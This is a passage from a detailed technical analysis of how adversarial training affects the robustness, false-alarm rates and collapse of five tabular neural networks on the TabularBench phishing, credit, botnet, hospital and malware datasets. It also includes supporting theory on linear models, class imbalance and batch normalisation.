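| RLN, phishing | 23.6 | 56.3 | 13.4 | 40.3 |
| VIME, phishing | 56.5 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 58.9 |
| TabTransformer, botnet | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN, botnet | 94.0 | 97.1 | 1.0 | 96.8 |
| VIME, botnet | 40.8 | 94.0 | 1.3 | 90.7 |

On phishing addresses, the attacker's larger search lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, so the main table overstates how safe they are. They are still much safer than the same networks with standard training. On the botnet data, the main table shows only a small gain for RLN, which understates the benefit because longer searches break the version with standard training. With the larger search, adversarial training raises RLN's accuracy under attack by almost 96 points. On the credit data, the accuracy of RLN and TabTransformer under attack stayed at about 66% and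 71% after adversarial training, whichever search the attacker used.

### Networks that were already robust

TabTransformer and STG resist CAA on the botnet data with or without adversarial training. STG's loss of 0.2 points amounts to one row. Gradient attacks fail against every network on this dataset, so the high accuracy might only reflect how much the 360 relations constrain the attacker. Simonetto tested this in the thesis by removing relations. With only the 34 limits on packet size in force, CAA reduced VIME to 0% and RLN to 72.0%, but TabTransformer stayed at 94.3% and STG at 95.3%. With all the relations in force and ten times the usual budget for changing the traffic, STG still had 95.3% and TabTransformer 86.5%.

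The difficulty of satisfying the rules therefore doesn't seem to explain why these two networks are robust. They would behave this way if they relied mainly on the 324 columns that an attacker can't change, but the experiments don't show whether they do.

*TabularBench* adds a fifth dataset, malware, where all five architectures were robust before adversarial training, which hardly changed their robust accuracy. The columns describe the libraries and functions that Windows programs import, the sections of each file and the frequency of each possible byte.

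| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 94 | 95 |
| RLN | 94 | 96 |
| VIME | 95 | 92 |
| STG | 93 | 93 |
| TabNet | 97 | 99 |

VIME's clean accuracy fell by the same three points, from 95% to 92%, so the attack had no success against it before or after adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues call these networks completely robust. They also describe the dataset as the hardest of the five to attack, because most columns take part in every relation. The claim of complete robustness calls for caution, because RLN also looked robust on the botnet data until the search became four times larger.

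### Small effects

Three networks had plenty of room to improve but gained little. On the credit data, VIME's robust accuracy rises from 2.4% to 10.4%, so an attacker can still get approval for about five in six of the loans the network would otherwise catch. On the hospital data, VIME gains 1.8 points and RLN gains 5.7, though RLN started higher and ends with the highest robust accuracy of the five networks, at 66.6%.

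When Simonetto and colleagues added synthetic loans to adversarial training on the credit data, VIME's robust accuracy rose above 50% with each of the six methods they used to generate the loans. Its result without synthetic loans therefore isn't a fixed limit of the architecture.

### Failures

TabNet fails on the credit and botnet datasets. After adversarial training, it catches none of the bad loans and only one of the roughly 400 botnet rows. Its clean accuracy falls from 67.4% to 0.0% on the credit data and from 96.1% to 0.2% on the botnet data. Robust accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, because TabNet was so easy to attack beforehand that this measure falls by only 0.4 points on the credit data and rises by 0.2 points on the botnet data.

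STG's failures are less complete. Adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy from 66.4% to 15.6% on the credit data and from 77.6% to 62.6% on the hospital data. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a useful measure is the share of correctly classified rows that stay correct under attack. On the credit data, that share is 81% before adversarial training and 78% after it. The network is about as hard to fool on the loans it classifies correctly, but it classifies less than a quarter as many correctly. On the hospital data, the share falls from 82% to 72%, so STG also became easier to fool there.

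All four failures are on datasets where the critical class is a minority (20% of loans, 8.6% of patients and 0.7% of network traffic). None is on the phishing or malware data, where the classes are about equal in size. Class imbalance may contribute to the failures, but the datasets also differ in size, columns and relations, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

Each cell of the table also comes from a single trained network. Simonetto and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds, but clean accuracy is identical across those seeds, so they varied the attack and not the training. A failure could therefore come from one unlucky training run. That is unlikely for TabNet, which also failed on the credit and botnet data in most of the adversarial training runs that used synthetic rows. STG's failure on the credit data looks less certain, because its robust accuracy was at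 least 36% with every kind of synthetic data.

### Differences between the published versions

In Simonetto and colleagues' *TabularBench*, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 18 of 25 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five. It fell for STG on the credit, botnet and hospital data, TabNet on the credit data and VIME on the malware data. One of the 18 rises is for TabNet on the botnet data, where the model still detects only one botnet row under attack. The paper's conclusion that adversarial training "improves adversarial accuracy for all the cases" overstates these results.

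The two 2024 papers also give different robust accuracies for STG on the hospital data before adversarial training: 63.8% in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and 50.3% in the main table of *TabularBench*. The 50.3% is almost certainly a copying mistake, because the detailed results in the *TabularBench* appendix give 0.638 and 50.3 is VIME's figure from the neighbouring column. The mistake makes STG's loss from adversarial training look like 5.1 points instead of 18.6. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy left both the sentence and the number in the final conference version of *TabularBench*.

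The 2023 version also reported that adversarial training "consistently improves" robustness. That was close to true for the networks it covered. It tested TabTransformer, RLN and VIME on the phishing, credit and botnet data, and robustness improved in eight of the nine combinations and stayed the same for TabTransformer on the botnet data. All four failures occurred with STG and TabNet, which the study did not include until 2024.

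The earlier version partly replicates the credit results. Its networks for that dataset have different clean accuracies from the later ones, so they seem to come from separate training runs. RLN rose from 0.1% to 66.1%, TabTransformer from 13.5% to 70.8% and VIME from 6.6% to 14.7%. In both versions, then, RLN and TabTransformer gained a lot and VIME gained little. STG and TabNet have no such second run without synthetic data. In early 2026, the TabularBench documentation still listed the original five datasets and five architectures.

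## Are the gains and collapses what they appear to be?

Most of the large gains in robust accuracy are real, but TabNet's gains come with so many false alarms that they are worth little, and one of the four failures is hardly a failure. The 20 comparisons don't reveal this because they measure accuracy only on the critical class, where a network can improve just by flagging more rows. In an appendix, Simonetto and colleagues also report each network's precision, overall accuracy, AUC and MCC, which reflect how it classifies harmless rows too.

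Simonetto and colleagues call robust accuracy the only relevant metric because they attack a single class. That makes sense for comparing attacks on the same network, but less so for judging a defence, because a bank or mail provider also has to deal with false alarms.

### From precision to false alarms

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-critical rows that a network flags. The appendix doesn't list it, but it can be calculated from precision and recall. After adversarial training on the phishing data, TabNet has a recall of 0.994 and a precision of 0.626. Half of the addresses are phishing, so TabNet flags about 59% of the legitimate ones.

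1. The network flags 994 of the 1,000 phishing addresses.
2. Those 994 are 62.6% of everything it flags, so it flags 994/0.626, or about 1,588 addresses.
3. The other 594 are legitimate, so the false-alarm rate is about 59%.

The network classifies 994 + 406 = 1,400 of the 2,000 addresses correctly, which matches the 70.0% overall accuracy in the appendix. The false-alarm rate with standard training, calculated the same way, is about 5%.

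For classes of unequal size, let R be recall, P precision and π the share of rows in the critical class. The false-alarm rate F is then

$$F = R\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

In the test data, π is about 20.1% for loans, 9.0% for hospital patients and 0.74% for network traffic.

The recall figures sometimes differ slightly from the clean accuracies in the 20 comparisons. For example, STG on the credit data has a recall of 17.2% but a clean accuracy of 15.6%. This is probably because the attack experiments used a sample of about 1,000 critical rows, whereas recall covers the whole test set.

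### The ten large gains

The table also gives the false-alarm rate (in per cent) and the MCC for the ten comparisons in which robust accuracy rose by at least 19 points.

| Dataset | Network | False alarms, before | False alarms, after | MCC, before | MCC, after | Robust gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 6 | 8 | 0.880 | 0.862 | 47.8 |
| | RLN | 6 | 9 | 0.891 | 0.867 | 45.4 |
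| | VIME | 7 | 8 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 20.3 |
| | STG | 9 | 22 | 0.839 | 0.734 | 32.0 |
| | TabNet | 5 | 59 | 0.892 | 0.495 | 80.8 |
| Credit | TabTransformer | 38 | 45 | 0.254 | 0.233 | 62.4 |
| | RLN | 37 | 39 | 0.255 | 0.245 | 63.0 |
| Botnet | VIME | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 53.2 |
| Hospital | TabTransformer | 19 | 20 | 0.383 | 0.373 | 19.2 |
| | TabNet | 23 | 98 | 0.365 | 0.003 | 53.1 |

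In seven of the ten, the MCC falls by less than 0.03. For RLN on the credit data, for example, recall goes from 0.685 to 0.693 and precision from 0.318 to 0.309. Out of 1,000 applications, 201 of them bad, it refuses about 138 bad loans before adversarial training and 139 after, while the number of good loans it refuses rises from about 296 to 311. That loss is small compared with the gain in robust accuracy, from 0% to 63%. RLN was not very good at identifying bad loans to begin with, though, and more than two thirds of its refusals are wrong both before and after.

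The adversarial training that produces VIME's gain on the botnet data doesn't reduce its performance on unchanged inputs. Judging from its precision and recall, VIME catches 387 of the 407 botnet rows in the test set and raises one false alarm, with or without adversarial training. Adversarial training even improves RLN on these data, cutting false alarms from about 88 to 42 with only two more botnet rows missed.

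TabNet's two gains look very different. On the hospital data, its clean accuracy is 98.4%, but its overall accuracy is only 10.4% because it flags almost everyone. Out of 1,000 patients, 90 of whom die, it flags about 89 of those who die and 895 of the 910 who survive. Its MCC of 0.003 means that its decisions carry almost no information about who will die. It isn't hard to fool either, since CAA can get about 41% of the correctly flagged patients past it.

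On the phishing data, TabNet is still somewhat useful because it flags phishing addresses more often than legitimate ones. But adversarial training may account for little of its 91.8% robust accuracy. Simonetto and colleagues also trained every architecture with synthetic rows mixed into the data. With standard rather than adversarial training, TabNet reached 94.8% robust accuracy with a 60% false-alarm rate when the synthetic addresses came from a generator called CTGAN. When they came from another generator, TVAE, it reached 89.1% with a false-alarm rate of only 22%.

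### How flagging more rows raises robust accuracy

Suppose a network gives a phishing address a score of 0.8, and the best attack lowers it to 0.4. The attack succeeds if the decision threshold is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.3. A lower threshold therefore raises robust accuracy without making the network's scores more stable, but it also causes more false alarms on legitimate addresses. Training can have the same effect at a fixed threshold if it raises the scores of all rows.

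This seems to explain much of STG's gain on phishing addresses. The next table covers all 14 STG networks that Simonetto and colleagues trained on these data. Five of the six sources of synthetic rows are generators, and the sixth, Cutmix, combines columns from two rows of the same class. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate and robust accuracy in per cent.

| Synthetic rows | Standard training | Adversarial training |
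|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 58.0 | 22 / 90.0 |
| TableGAN | 6 / 46.9 | 15 / 80.9 |
| Cutmix | 7 / 39.7 | 8 / 42.7 |
| WGAN | 10 / 65.5 | 15 / 81.2 |
| CTGAN | 11 / 69.3 | 15 / 79.8 |
| TVAE | 11 / 68.8 | 18 / 79.5 |
| GOGGLE | 13 / 74.5 | 18 / 85.6 |

Robust accuracy rises with the false-alarm rate, and networks with standard and adversarial training fall on roughly the same curve. With Cutmix, adversarial training hardly changes either the false-alarm rate or robust accuracy. The networks learned from different data, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would be to lower the standard STG network's threshold until it flags 22% of legitimate addresses, then attack it again. If its robust accuracy came close to 90%, a different threshold could have given STG the same gain as adversarial training.

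RLN passes a similar check on the same dataset. With standard training and CTGAN addresses, its false-alarm rate is 6.2% and its robust accuracy is 21.9%, the highest of its seven standard versions. With adversarial training and TableGAN addresses, its false-alarm rate is almost the same, at 6.6%, but its robust accuracy is 55.5%. A lower threshold probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

TabTransformer on the credit data needs the same check, because adversarial training raises its false-alarm rate from 38% to 45%. When GOGGLE's synthetic loans were added to the training data, the adversarially trained network had a false-alarm rate of 35% and a robust accuracy of 60.5%. It refuses fewer good loans than the network with standard training, which has a robust accuracy of 7.9%, so most of TabTransformer's gain looks genuine.

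### The four failures

A network can fail in two ways. In a threshold failure, it still ranks critical rows above the others, but nearly all the scores fall on the same side of the threshold. In a ranking failure, it orders the rows poorly. The AUC depends only on the order, so it is high in a threshold failure and low in a ranking failure.

| Network and data | | Overall accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUC | MCC |
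|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, credit | before | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.326 | 0.722 | 0.262 |
| | after | 0.799 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.656 | 0.000 |
| TabNet, botnet | before | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.959 |
| | after | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.978 | 0.035 |
| STG, credit | before | 0.646 | 0.660 | 0.317 | 0.709 | 0.245 |
| | after | 0.788 | 0.172 | 0.432 | 0.679 | 0.170 |
| STG, hospital | before | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.260 | 0.866 | 0.361 |
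| | after | 0.875 | 0.627 | 0.381 | 0.865 | 0.424 |

Overall accuracy rises in three of these four failures. After adversarial training, TabNet predicts that almost every borrower in the credit data will repay. Because 79.9% of them do, its accuracy is 79.9%, up from 65.6% before the training. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would take this for an improvement. The network also ranks borrowers less accurately than before, although its AUC of 0.656 is still better than chance.

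TabNet's collapse on the botnet data is much closer to a pure threshold failure. It catches one botnet row, and its precision of 0.5 means it flags only two of about 55,000 rows. Yet it scores a random botnet row higher than a random normal row 97.8% of the time.

After adversarial training, STG refuses far fewer applications on the credit data. Out of 1,000 applications, it used to refuse 133 of the 201 bad loans and about 286 of the 799 good ones. It now refuses about 35 bad loans and 45 good ones. Its false-alarm rate falls from 36% to 6%, so it isn't broken in the way TabNet is, but it approves about five in six bad loans.

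On the hospital data, STG doesn't really collapse, since its AUC barely changes. It misses more of the patients who die, but the share of survivors it wrongly flags falls from 22% to 10%, a trade-off some hospitals might prefer.

The adversarially trained STG network's loss of 18.6 points in robust accuracy also looks like a consequence of flagging fewer patients. Two STG networks with standard training and synthetic patients have robust accuracies of 38.5% at a recall of 57% and 49.8% at a recall of 68%. A straight line between them gives about 45% at a recall of 63%, which is the adversarially trained network's recall, and that network's robust accuracy is 45.2%. On this evidence, adversarial training mostly changed how many patients STG flags on the hospital data and made it neither easier nor harder to fool.

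### Constant predictions score 0% or 100%

On the botnet data, TabNet classifies all traffic as normal after adversarial training with Cutmix, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 0%. After adversarial training with TVAE, it classifies all traffic as botnet, and both accuracies are 100%. Both networks are useless at their thresholds, but they rank traffic almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.982 and 0.976.

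Robust accuracy can even be perfect when a model ranks patients worse than chance. After adversarial training with CTGAN's synthetic patients, RLN flags every patient, so its robust accuracy is 100%, but its AUC is 0.425.

The benchmark's leaderboard has the same problem. A 2024 screenshot in the paper by Simonetto and colleagues ranks STG networks on the botnet data by robust accuracy. An adversarially trained network ranks first, with 98.3%. It catches 400 of the 407 botnet rows, but its precision is 0.0127, so it must flag about 31,500 rows (400/0.0127). About 31,000 of those are false alarms, or 57% of all normal traffic. The plain STG network with standard training ranks lower, at 95.3%, but raises only seven false alarms.

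Simonetto and colleagues look for collapse but define it too narrowly, as an MCC of 0. TabNet's MCC is 0.035 on the botnet data and 0.003 on the hospital data, so neither network counts as collapsed, even though one flags almost no cases and the other flags almost all of them.

### What a new threshold could recover

An operator can move the threshold without retraining the network, by running it on validation data, choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate and setting the threshold to match. The benchmark's training process did not prevent a badly placed threshold, because Simonetto and colleagues chose each architecture's settings by AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

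A rough estimate of the benefit is possible if the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. In that case

$$R = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-F)\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula fits STG on the credit data well. It predicts a recall of 66.0% before adversarial training, which is the true figure, and 17.8% afterwards, when the true figure is 17.2%.

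| Network and data | False-alarm rate before adversarial training | Recall before | Estimated recall after, at the same false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG, credit | 36% | 66% | 61% |
| TabNet, credit | 35% | 67% | 57% |
| TabNet, hospital | 23% | 80% | 73% |

A new threshold would therefore recover most of the lost recall on the credit data and make TabNet usable again on the hospital data. On phishing addresses, it could probably raise TabNet's overall accuracy from 70% to about 86%, since an adversarially trained TabNet with TVAE's synthetic addresses reaches 86.4% despite a slightly lower AUC (0.942 against 0.947).

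The botnet case is harder to judge because normal rows are so common. An AUC of 0.978 could mean that 2.2% of normal rows, about 1,200, score above a typical botnet row. Catching even half of the botnet rows would then bring three times as many false alarms as there are botnet rows. But the same AUC could also mean that 95.6% of botnet rows score above all normal traffic and the rest are scattered at random, since 0.956 + 0.044 × 0.5 = 0.978. A new threshold would then restore a detector that catches 95.6% of botnet rows with no false alarms. With standard training, TabTransformer has an AUC of 0.979 and catches 388 botnet rows with seven false alarms, so the second case is possible.

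None of this recovers robust accuracy, which would have to be measured again. On the credit data, the collapsed TabNet caught essentially no bad loans, so CAA had nothing to attack, and the robust accuracy of 0.0% doesn't show how easily an attacker could move the network's scores. With a new threshold, the network would catch about 57% of bad loans, and its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 57%. On the hospital data, a higher threshold would remove some of TabNet's false alarms but also make it easier for an attacker to get the patients it still flags past the network, so its robust accuracy of 58.4% would probably fall.

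The fairest comparison would set every network to the same false-alarm rate before attacking it. TabularBench provides its trained networks for download, so this would not require training new ones.

### One training run per result

Each result appears to come from a single training run. The clean accuracies are identical across the five random seeds, and the number of published networks for each dataset, 70, matches the number of combinations of five architectures, seven choices of synthetic data (including none) and two kinds of training.

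The small spreads in robust accuracy, usually below one point, reflect only randomness in the attack. Gains of 50 or 60 points are unlikely to vanish in a second run, especially since RLN and TabTransformer showed similar gains in the 2023 version of the study. A change as small as VIME's 1.8 points on the hospital data could easily vanish.

A single run also makes it hard to attribute TabNet's failures to adversarial training, because TabNet sometimes failed with standard training too. With standard training, it worked on the original credit data, but it caught at most 4.2% of the bad loans with all six kinds of synthetic loans. On the botnet data, it caught nothing with three of the five kinds of synthetic traffic.

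## Why does training drive some networks towards a single answer?

Nobody has established why adversarial training makes TabNet give almost every row the same label, or why it makes STG approve most bad loans. A linear model provably does best by ignoring its input if the attacker's budget is large enough, but that explanation doesn't fit TabNet's results well. TabNet also often collapses with standard training when the data include synthetic rows, so the cause probably lies partly in its architecture or in the way Simonetto and colleagues trained it.

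### The linear case

Take a logistic regression with the score z = w·x + b, and let y be +1 for the critical class and −1 for the other class. The margin yz is positive when the model is right, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−yz)). An attacker who adds δ to the row changes the margin by y(w·δ). With an L2 budget of ε, the most harmful δ points directly against the correct answer along the weights, and it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Adversarial training therefore minimises

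$$L(w,b)=\mathbb{E}\,\ln\left(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|}\right)$$

The term ε‖w‖ acts as a charge for having weights at all. A model with w = 0 avoids the charge, but it gives every row the same score. To see when that is worth doing, start at w = 0 with two classes of equal size and b = 0, and give the weights a small length t in some direction u. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\varepsilon-\frac{1}{2}\,u\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)\right)$$

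where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average rows of the two classes. The most promising direction runs from μ₋ to μ₊, and in that direction u·(μ₊ − μ₋) is simply the distance between the averages. If ε is at least half that distance, the rate is zero or positive in every direction, so no small step away from w = 0 lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), no large step lowers it either. A constant prediction is then the best that this model can do. With such a budget, the attacker can move the average member of each class to the midpoint between the classes.

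Unequal class sizes don't change this limit. If the critical class makes up a share π of the rows, the best constant score is π, and the rate becomes π(1 − π)(2ε − u·(μ₊ − μ₋)), which reaches zero at the same ε.

Published theory supports this explanation. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the lowered-margin formula for any way of measuring distance. It also gives the exact budget at which all weights become zero in linear regression, ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X holds the rows and y the targets. With equal numbers of +1 and −1 targets, this budget is half the distance between the class averages. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that a large enough budget makes a constant classifier optimal for models with three or more classes.

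Below the limit, adversarial training shrinks the weights, much as ridge regression and the Lasso do by adding a penalty for large weights. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients and found very similar weights over much of the range. But L2 adversarial training shrinks the weights to exactly zero at a finite budget, whereas under ridge regression they only approach zero.

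The change can also be abrupt. Suppose we train a linear regression on a single row of length 1 with a target of 1. The best model fits the row perfectly at any budget below 1, but its weights are all zero at any budget above 1.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model reads one feature, which follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes. The AUC then determines the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations:

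$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table compares a hard problem with an easy one, both with classes of equal size and a budget of 0.5 standard deviations.

| | AUC 0.72 | AUC 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class averages | 0.82 | 2.90 |
| Half the distance | 0.41 | 1.45 |
| Accuracy of the midpoint rule, no attack | 66% | 93% |
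| Accuracy of the midpoint rule, ε = 0.5 | 46% | 83% |
| Accuracy of a constant answer | 50% | 50% |

In the first problem, the attacker can shift the feature by more than half the distance between the classes. Under attack, a rule that separates the classes at the midpoint does worse than always predicting the same class, so adversarial training sets the feature's weight to zero. In the second problem, the feature remains useful.

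A more flexible model wouldn't help in the first problem. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, show that for two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same spread, the midpoint rule has the lowest possible error under an L2 attack, provided the decision boundary is continuous. That error reaches 50% when ε is half the distance between the class averages.

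The AUC values in the example resemble those of the credit and botnet networks, but the example is only an illustration. RLN and TabTransformer also have AUCs of about 0.72 on the credit data, and both have high robust accuracy after adversarial training. These networks use many columns, so the distance between their class averages isn't the distance along one score. The benchmark also applies its budget of 0.5 to scaled columns, most of which the attacker can't change, and uses that budget only during testing.

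The training recipe makes a constant answer even less likely to be optimal. Simonetto and colleagues left half of each batch unchanged, and the loss on those rows does not penalize large weights. Averaging over both halves doubles the smallest ε at which a constant is optimal for a linear model, from half the distance between the class averages to the whole distance. In the first example that distance is 0.82 standard deviations, so an ε of 0.5 would shrink the weight, but not to zero.

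At the published training budget of about 0.016, a constant answer would be optimal only if the average bad loan and the average good loan were within 0.016 of each other across all columns combined. Suppose 40% of bad loans and 20% of good loans run for 60 months. A single 0/1 column for the term would then separate the averages by 0.2, more than 12 times the budget. TabNet and STG may have been trained with a larger budget, because the published figure dates from before the study included them. Unless their budget was much larger, the linear mechanism can't explain their failures.

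### TabNet also collapses with standard training

The tables in *TabularBench* contain stronger evidence about the cause. A network is near-constant here if it flags under 5% of the rows in both classes, or over 95% in both. The table shows how many TabNet networks are near-constant, including those trained with synthetic rows.

| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
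| Phishing | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Credit | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Botnet | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Hospital | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Total | 14 of 27 | 20 of 27 |

Across the other four architectures, only four of 108 networks are near-constant with standard training, and five of 108 with adversarial training. All nine had synthetic rows from CTGAN or TVAE in their training data. The problem is therefore largely specific to TabNet, and it doesn't require an attack.

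Adversarial training still seems to make the problem worse. Without synthetic rows, TabNet works on all four datasets after standard training, but after adversarial training it gives nearly the same answer for every input on three of them. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is hard to dismiss as chance because the same architecture often collapses elsewhere.

The AUCs show that these networks still respond to their input. A network that ignored its input, such as a linear model with w = 0, would have an AUC of 0.5, but none of the 34 near-constant TabNet networks has an AUC below 0.638, and the lowest on the botnet data is 0.976. An explanation for TabNet therefore has to account for scores that shift or bunch together but keep their order.

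A few of the other failures look more like a loss of information. With CTGAN's synthetic patients, VIME flags everyone and has an AUC of 0.482 under both standard and adversarial training.

Simonetto and colleagues looked for the cause in the synthetic data. On the credit data, they compared WGAN's loans, which they associated with collapse, to loans from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they considered healthy. They compared the distributions of important columns, ran three statistical tests, and trained a classifier to tell WGAN's loans from TableGAN's. The classifier did no better than guessing. They concluded that no obvious property of the synthetic loans explained the collapse.

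Their comparison could hardly have found an explanation, because they defined collapse as an MCC of exactly 0, which excluded the near-failures with the other two generators. After standard training, TabNet caught only 1.6% of bad loans with TableGAN's data and 4.2% with CTGAN's, so these outcomes differed little from collapse.

### Capacity and the start of training

Limited capacity can cause collapse on images. The smallest digit network that Mądry and colleagues tested had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and a layer of 64 units. Standard training gave it good accuracy, but training against PGD made it predict the same class every time. They argue that a boundary that keeps a whole ball of changed inputs around each original on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the originals. If a small network can't represent such a boundary,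 training sacrifices its clean accuracy for whatever robustness is possible.

There is no such evidence for the tabular networks, because Simonetto and colleagues didn't report results for different sizes of the same architecture. A shortage of capacity for robust boundaries also doesn't explain why TabNet collapses with standard training, which uses no adversarial examples.

A network may also have enough capacity for a good solution and still fail to reach it. Liu and colleagues followed image networks through their first 2,000 weight updates. With a large ε, the gradients were small and the weights stayed close to their random starting values, where a network is little better than one that always gives the same answer. With a small ε, the weights quickly moved away from those values and the training error fell. Other researchers have obtained small, robust networks by pruning large ones,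 so good weights for a small network can exist even when adversarial training from a random start doesn't find them.

Liu and colleagues also describe how a network can become permanently stuck. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every row is "dead", and adversarial training tends to produce dead units because an attacker can't change their output. If every unit in a layer is dead, the layers after it receive the same input for every row, so the network always gives the same answer. The layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning. This mostly happened in narrow networks with a large ε. It can't be what happened to TabNet, because a constant answer would produce an AUC of 0.5.

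The clearest evidence that the starting weights matter comes from Shaeiri and colleagues. When they trained digit classifiers from random weights, the adversarial loss hardly fell once ε exceeded about 0.35. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the PGD settings made little difference. But when they started from a network already trained adversarially at ε = 0.3, five more passes through the data at ε = 0.4 produced 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4, so optimisation had caused the earlier failure. Weights from standard training did not work as a starting point.

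Even linear models can be slow to train adversarially. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied gradient descent on data that a linear model can separate even under attack. The weights eventually point in the right direction, whatever the step size. But for any attack budget and any number of training steps, they construct a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum when training stops. On the same kind of dataset, the loss also keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues. A good robust model may therefore exist even if the adversarial loss is high at the end of training.

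These results concern large budgets or specially constructed datasets. The published tabular budget looks small by comparison, so a bad start is unlikely to be the main cause. But in columns with a few extreme values, even a tiny budget can be large for most rows. For example, if incomes run from 0 to 2 million with a standard deviation of 30,000, a scaled change of 0.016 is a change of 32,000, which is more than one standard deviation.

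### Class imbalance

Class imbalance can make a linear model predict a single label at a much smaller budget than the one at which its weights reach zero. Imbalance doesn't change the latter budget. Suppose 20% of loans are bad and the model refuses a loan when its predicted probability of being bad is at least 50%. As adversarial training shrinks the weights, these probabilities bunch together around 20%, until no loan reaches 50%. The model then approves every loan, but its scores still rank them by risk. TabNet's results on the credit data show this pattern.

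Theory supports the distinction between the loss and the threshold. According to *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023), a model with nearly the lowest possible adversarial loss also has nearly the lowest possible error under attack if its threshold is optimal. With a fixed threshold, a low adversarial loss doesn't guarantee a low error under attack.

Imbalance also seems to push TabNet towards a single answer. On the three datasets with a small critical class, 33 of 40 TabNet networks are near-constant, compared with one of 14 on the balanced phishing data. That one network was adversarially trained with TableGAN's synthetic addresses and catches only 0.8% of phishing addresses, so TabNet can collapse without any imbalance in the original data.

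On the hospital data, all seven adversarially trained TabNet networks flag nearly every patient as likely to die, although only 9% do. This is a bigger difficulty for the imbalance explanation, because a pull towards the more common answer would make the networks predict that every patient survives.

One possible reason is that training already compensated for class imbalance. Under the bell-curve model, a network with STG's AUC of 0.709 on the credit data should catch about 8% of bad loans if training treats every loan equally, and about 65% if it gives the two classes equal total weight. After standard training, STG catches 66%. Its results on the hospital data fit equal weighting just as well. The training formula in Simonetto's thesis contains no class weights, so the equal weighting is an inference from these results.

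If this is right, a network that learned nothing would give every row a score of 0.5, exactly at the threshold. Scores that bunch together would then bunch around 0.5, and a small shift could push nearly all of them to one side or the other. That would explain why TabNet sometimes flags every row and sometimes none. Imbalance would then matter mainly because there are so few critical rows, and less because the other answer is more common. The botnet training set has only about 1,000 critical rows among 143,000, so a network that gives them half the total weight learns largely from very few examples.

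The synthetic loans provide another test. Simonetto and colleagues compared three generators, and the share of bad loans differs by 29 percentage points between two of them. Half of each training batch was synthetic, so the share in the batches differed by about 14 points. TabNet approved nearly everyone after standard training with either generator's loans.

### Batch normalisation, masks and gates

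TabNet relies on batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a similar scale. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the current batch's average from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. After training, the network has to handle rows one at a time, so it uses running averages collected during training. If the training batches differ from the rows the network processes later, those averages are wrong for the new rows, and many scores can shift in the same direction.

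That could explain both kinds of collapse. Half of each batch consisted of altered rows in adversarial training and synthetic rows in standard training with synthetic data, but Simonetto and colleagues tested the networks on real rows. A shift would also leave the order of the scores largely intact, which any explanation must do to fit the AUCs. They tuned TabNet's momentum, which controls how quickly the running averages follow new batches, and the value they chose may have suited only the original data.

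This is a hypothesis, and some results don't obviously fit it. For example, TabNet works on the botnet data after standard training with WGAN or TableGAN rows. Rows from those generators may resemble real traffic more closely, but nobody has compared the running averages.

TabNet's column-selection masks are another possible cause. If they concentrate on a few columns, PGD can use its whole budget on those, and the network may respond by shifting its masks to other columns. That changes the altered rows in turn, so training may never settle. But the collapsed networks still rank rows well, so their masks must be letting useful information through.

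STG's training adds a penalty for each gate that is likely to be open. Adversarial training makes a vulnerable column less useful, while the penalty for reading it stays the same. A penalty that worked well for standard training could then close gates that the network still needs. STG's AUC falls from 0.709 to 0.679 on the credit data, which is consistent with lost columns, but it hardly changes on the hospital data.

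Adversarial training on loans went badly for STG only in the run without synthetic loans. With each of the six kinds of synthetic loans, STG's recall after adversarial training is at most one point lower than after standard training on the same data, and up to 11 points higher. The bad run therefore looks more like the result of a sensitive setting or bad luck than of a basic conflict between gates and adversarial training.

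### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

A collapsed network gives one answer whether or not anybody attacks it. Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure with almost the opposite symptoms. A network trained against a weak attack, typically one-step FGSM, learns to resist only that attack. Its accuracy on unchanged inputs stays high, but its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero.

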